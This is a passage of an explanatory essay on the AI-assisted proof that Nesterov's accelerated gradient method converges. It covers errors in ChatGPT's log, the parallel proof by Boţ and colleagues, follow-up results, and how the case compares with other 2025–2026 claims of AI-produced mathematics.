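The repair is short. The subtracted integral does not depend on z, so it cancels when one takes the difference for two minimizers a and b. What remains is

F_a − F_b = ‖X − a + (t/2)X'‖² − ‖X − b + (t/2)X'‖²,

which is exactly half of E_a − E_b. Both E_a and E_b converge, so the difference F_a − F_b converges even if F_a and F_b do not. The log needs only the difference.

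The other faulty step is ChatGPT's move from X + (t/2)X' to X itself. This step needs late times at which the path is close to a cluster point and t‖X'‖ is close to zero, so that the velocity term is negligible. To find them, ChatGPT uses the claim that the integral of t‖X'‖² is finite, and writes that this follows from the energy. This is the second integral from the older proofs, so a reader who knew the history of the problem had reason to question the claim. In the spiral example, this integral is also infinite.

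Even if the integral were finite, the next calculation would be wrong. According to the log, t‖X'‖² is at least ε² wherever t‖X'‖ exceeds ε, so the times when t‖X'‖ exceeds ε have finite total length. The correct lower bound is ε²/t. With ε = 0.1 and t = 1,000, that is 0.00001 instead of 0.01. Under the correct bound, the total length can be infinite. For example, t‖X'‖ could exceed ε on a stretch of length 10ᵏ/k² starting at t = 10ᵏ for every positive whole number k. These stretches have infinite total length because they keep getting longer (about 111 at k = 3 and 27,800 at k = 6), but the integral of 1/t over all of them is finite.

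The averaging step in the published proof avoids the search for slow moments. Applying it to F_a − F_b replaces the faulty passage with one integration and makes the two integrals unnecessary.

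## How optimization researchers responded, and how the case compares with other claims of 2025

Ryu announced the results in posts on X between October 21 and 24, 2025. He began with the continuous-time proof at r = 3 and ended with a proof for the algorithm. On October 24, Boţ and colleagues sent Jang and Ryu their own manuscript, which also proved that the points of NAG converge and covered a wider class of problems.

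### Two proofs in four days

Boţ and his co-authors learned of the first post from a colleague, Tony Silveti-Falls. They call Ryu's continuous-time argument "surprisingly simple" and present their theorem as its counterpart for the algorithm. Jang and Ryu agree that Boţ's manuscript built on the post of October 21, not the one of October 24. Boţ and his colleagues say the discrete case was still unsolved when they submitted their first version. Their preprint has the lower serial number of the two, but neither team gives times of day.

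Bauschke and Moursi write that Ryu's team and Boţ's team worked "independently and in parallel", but this is true only of the discrete case. Boţ and colleagues started from Ryu's proof of the continuous case, so their paper is weak evidence that the theorem would have appeared in 2025 without him.

The teams also borrowed from each other. Boţ and colleagues write in a footnote that they pointed Jang and Ryu to the averaging lemma that now completes the discrete proof. They call the version Ryu posted on October 24 "unnecessarily convoluted" and credit the lemma with simplifying it. Jang and Ryu cite the lemma's source but do not say how they found it. The footnote is plausible, because Boţ co-wrote that source and was in touch with Jang and Ryu before they released their paper. If it is right, ChatGPT's own proof of the discrete theorem was probably the longer October 24 version, and human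 specialists supplied the shortcut used in the paper.

Boţ and colleagues, in turn, credit Ryu's last post for a short induction showing that the points stay bounded. Their original argument covered only a particular family of momentum sequences. With the induction, their theorem holds under the same condition on tₖ as Jang and Ryu's.

### Infinite dimensions and corners

Boţ and colleagues' theorem holds in Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Infinite-dimensional spaces arise when the unknown is a function, such as a continuous signal, instead of a finite list of numbers. In an infinite-dimensional space, a bounded sequence may have no cluster point in the ordinary sense. For example, the points (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on all lie at distance 1 from the origin, but they have no such cluster point because they are all √2 apart. They still converge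 weakly to the origin, because their inner product with any fixed vector goes to zero.

The argument, which subtracts two energies, carries over almost unchanged to weak convergence. The difference between the squared distances from xₖ to two minimizers a and b depends on xₖ only through its inner product with a − b, and weak convergence is defined by such inner products.

The proof also carries over to FISTA, the version of the method that Beck and Teboulle had used on images. FISTA minimizes the sum of two functions, one of which may have corners, and follows each gradient step with a second step for that function. The energy has the same form as before, with the sum in place of f.

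### What specialists did with the proof

Specialists took up the result quickly. Bauschke and Moursi call it "remarkable" and wrote a step-by-step version for teaching, which they think undergraduates can follow after introductory courses in convex optimization and functional analysis. In *Strong Convergence of FISTA for Affinely Constrained Convex Quadratic Minimization* (2026), Bartz, Bauschke and colleagues call the result "seminal" and credit both teams. They mention AI only in their references, in the title of Jang and Ryu's paper.

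Bauschke and Moursi also identify the new step in the argument. Convergence of the points is usually proved with Opial's lemma, which requires their distance to every minimizer to converge. Bauschke and Moursi use a weaker condition, that the inner product of xₖ with w₁ − w₂ converges for any two cluster points w₁ and w₂. A bounded sequence that meets this condition must converge, by the same comparison of two cluster points as in Jang and Ryu's proof. Bauschke and Moursi call sequences with this property Salzo sequences, after Saverio Salzo, who soon extended the theorem to inexact computations and to stochastic gradients (estimates of the gradient from random samples). Ordinary gradient descent also produces Salzo sequences.

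In their worked example, FISTA tends to about (0.483, 0.517), while the unaccelerated method tends to (1, 0). In January 2026 they gave the example to four chatbots. Grok 4 and ChatGPT-5.2 found the same numerical limit for FISTA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested (½, ½), and Gemini 3 answered (1, 0), the limit of the unaccelerated method. No person or chatbot found an exact formula for the limit.

Other researchers asked when the method converges strongly, meaning that the distance to the limit goes to zero, and not just weakly. The two are equivalent in finite dimensions. In November 2025, Moursi and colleagues proved strong convergence for quadratic functions, with or without linear equality constraints, under some technical conditions. Bartz and colleagues removed those conditions five months later.

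Their proof compares two runs of the method. Let T be the map that performs one step without momentum. For these problems one can shift the origin so that T is linear. Let p be the minimizer nearest to x₀. For any small ε, there is a point u₀ such that u₀ − Tu₀ lies within ε of x₀ − p. Run the method from u₀ as well, and call its points uₖ. Because T is linear, the points

dₖ = xₖ − p − (uₖ − Tuₖ)

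are themselves a run of the method, and this run starts within ε of the minimizer 0. The method never gets farther from a minimizer than it started, so every dₖ stays within ε of 0. Since uₖ − Tuₖ goes to zero, xₖ eventually stays within about ε of p, for any choice of ε. The theorem covers functions such as f(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²/4 + x₃²/9 + …), whose curvature has no positive lower bound, and it appears to be new even for plain NAG.

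He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory convergence and o(t^{-2}) rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics*, treated problems with constraints Ax = b. Their differential equation has a second variable that changes over time and weights violations of the constraints. They proved that the trajectories converge at critical damping in finite dimensions, without requiring f to be L-smooth, and they believe this is the first such result for a system of this kind.

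They rely on an integral that stays finite at r = 3. For a minimizer z, let D(t) be the height of f(z) above the tangent plane to f at X(t). In the unconstrained case, the derivative of the energy E_z is exactly −2tD(t). Since E_z starts at 2‖x₀ − z‖² and is never negative, ∫ tD(t) dt is at most ‖x₀ − z‖². He and colleagues use a similar bound to show that the gradient converges along the path.

Ryu's example of an infinitely long path also came out of this line of work. He compared it with gradient flow, which moves downhill without momentum, on the same function. Near the minimizer, gradient flow goes straight in and arrives in finite time, while the path with momentum circles the minimizer forever. From a distance of 0.02, gradient flow's travel time is about 0.1, calculated from the function's formula.

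### The case against making much of it

Commentators online were less impressed than the specialists. Some argued that an expert had guided ChatGPT for so long that nobody could tell which of them was mainly responsible for the proof. Others found it suspicious that a second group had a similar result almost at once, which suggested that the problem would soon have been solved anyway. The proof is also very short, which can mean that few people had seriously tried to find one.

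The objection that Ryu steered ChatGPT is largely right. He decided what to try and what to keep, and accounts differ even on the decisive step.

The second group's work is a poor reason for doubt, because it started from Ryu's post. The group's paper suggests that the missing step was hard to find. Boţ had helped publish the averaging lemma five months earlier, and the energy function was decades old, so he and his co-authors already had almost everything they needed for the discrete theorem. The missing step was to subtract one energy from another, and they finished within about three days of seeing it.

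Jang and Ryu reply to the point about difficulty in the revised version of their paper. They recall that several researchers, including Ryu, had worked on the problem and missed the key step. The published attempts are consistent with this. Attouch and colleagues proved convergence only in one dimension, and Chambolle and Dossal changed the momentum. Opial's lemma may have made the step easier to miss, since applying it involves looking at the distance to one minimizer at a time.

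Ryu picked this problem because he suspected that a short proof existed, and the proof he found with ChatGPT's help is short. His success is evidence that ChatGPT could help find an overlooked trick, but it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would have done on a problem that needs a fifty-page proof.

### Other claims from 2025

A few days before Ryu's first post, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrongly claimed on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found solutions that were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. In November, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which Weil co-wrote, included part of the Erdős work in a chapter on literature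 search.

Ryu's claim did not have this weakness. Specialists who worked on the convergence question had described it in print as open, and nobody has since found an earlier proof.

In August, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had tried something more modest, also in convex optimization. The problem was to find which fixed step sizes η guarantee that gradient descent's function values, plotted after each step, form a convex curve, meaning that each step lowers the value by no more than the step before. The first version of a recent paper by other researchers proved that η ≤ 1/L is enough and that anything above 1.75/L can fail. The second version closed the gap by proving that η ≤ 1.75/L is enough. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the condition. After seventeen and a half minutes, it produced a proof for 1.5/L, which covers two thirds of the gap.

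The proof is short. Let Δ be the change in the gradient from one step to the next. Standard inequalities for smooth convex functions show that the drop in value at one step exceeds the drop at the next by at least

(3/(2L) − η)‖Δ‖²,

which is not negative when η ≤ 1.5/L. The human proof of the full result needed a cleverer weighting of inequalities. Bubeck judged that some experts could have found GPT-5's improvement in hours and that most would have needed a few days. Ryu, by comparison, had already spent more than 40 hours on his problem without progress.

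In September 2025, Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi proposed the "Gödel Test", a test of whether a model can prove simple conjectures that nobody has proved yet. They wrote five in combinatorial optimization and gave GPT-5 one or two source papers for each, without revealing the answer they expected. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems, and one of these refuted the conjecture that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. It failed on a problem that required combining ideas from two papers, and on the hardest one it proposed a sensible algorithm but could not analyze it. Like Ryu's problem, these were unsolved, but Feldman and Karbasi had chosen them to be easy, and no one had spent years on them.

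Ryu steered the model much more than Bubeck or Feldman and Karbasi did. Bubeck wrote a single prompt, although the paper he attached specified exactly what to improve. An experiment by the physicist Alexandru Lupsasca, which Bubeck and colleagues also describe, is closer to Ryu's way of working. Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, which he had already worked out himself. After five minutes it gave the wrong answer that there were none. In a new chat, he first asked about the same equation in flat space, which it solved. When he then repeated the original question, it found all the symmetries. Jang and Ryu saw the same pattern with the discrete theorem, and in both cases a person who knew the field chose the easier problem to start with.

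The two proofs were also checked differently. Bubeck went through GPT-5's proof himself and inspected its reasoning for signs of a web search, which could have led it to the published answer. Ryu and a student checked the convergence proof before the announcement, but the best evidence for it came afterwards, when Boţ and colleagues and then Bauschke and Moursi wrote out their own proofs. These specialists rebuilt only the part they needed, which did not include the theorem for r below 3 that Jang and Ryu later withdrew because of an error.

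Ryu has since worked on automating such checks. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) describes AutoOPT, a system that designs optimization methods. It first searches for a good method numerically. Language models then look for an exact formula and a convergence proof. The program Lean checks every logical step of the proof, a check that the withdrawn theorem's proof would have failed. People then interpret the result and write it up.

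### What followed in 2026

The problems soon became much harder. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that in September the company announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The model proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after one by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a co-author. Rumors spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and the company denied all allegations. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October. An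 AI proof of another Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Credit for these results has gone mainly to the models, whereas Jang and Ryu called their own proof "AI-assisted". The October release also makes Ryu's way of working look labor-intensive, since a hundred results at twelve hours of an expert's time each would take 1,200 hours.

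Ryu described his role in both papers, and it changed between them. In October 2025, he corrected ChatGPT's mistakes and decided which ideas to pursue. Six months later, in the paper on infinitely long paths, he wrote that the proofs were due entirely to OpenAI's internal model and that his role was "simply to digest the proofs" and make the write-up clearer.
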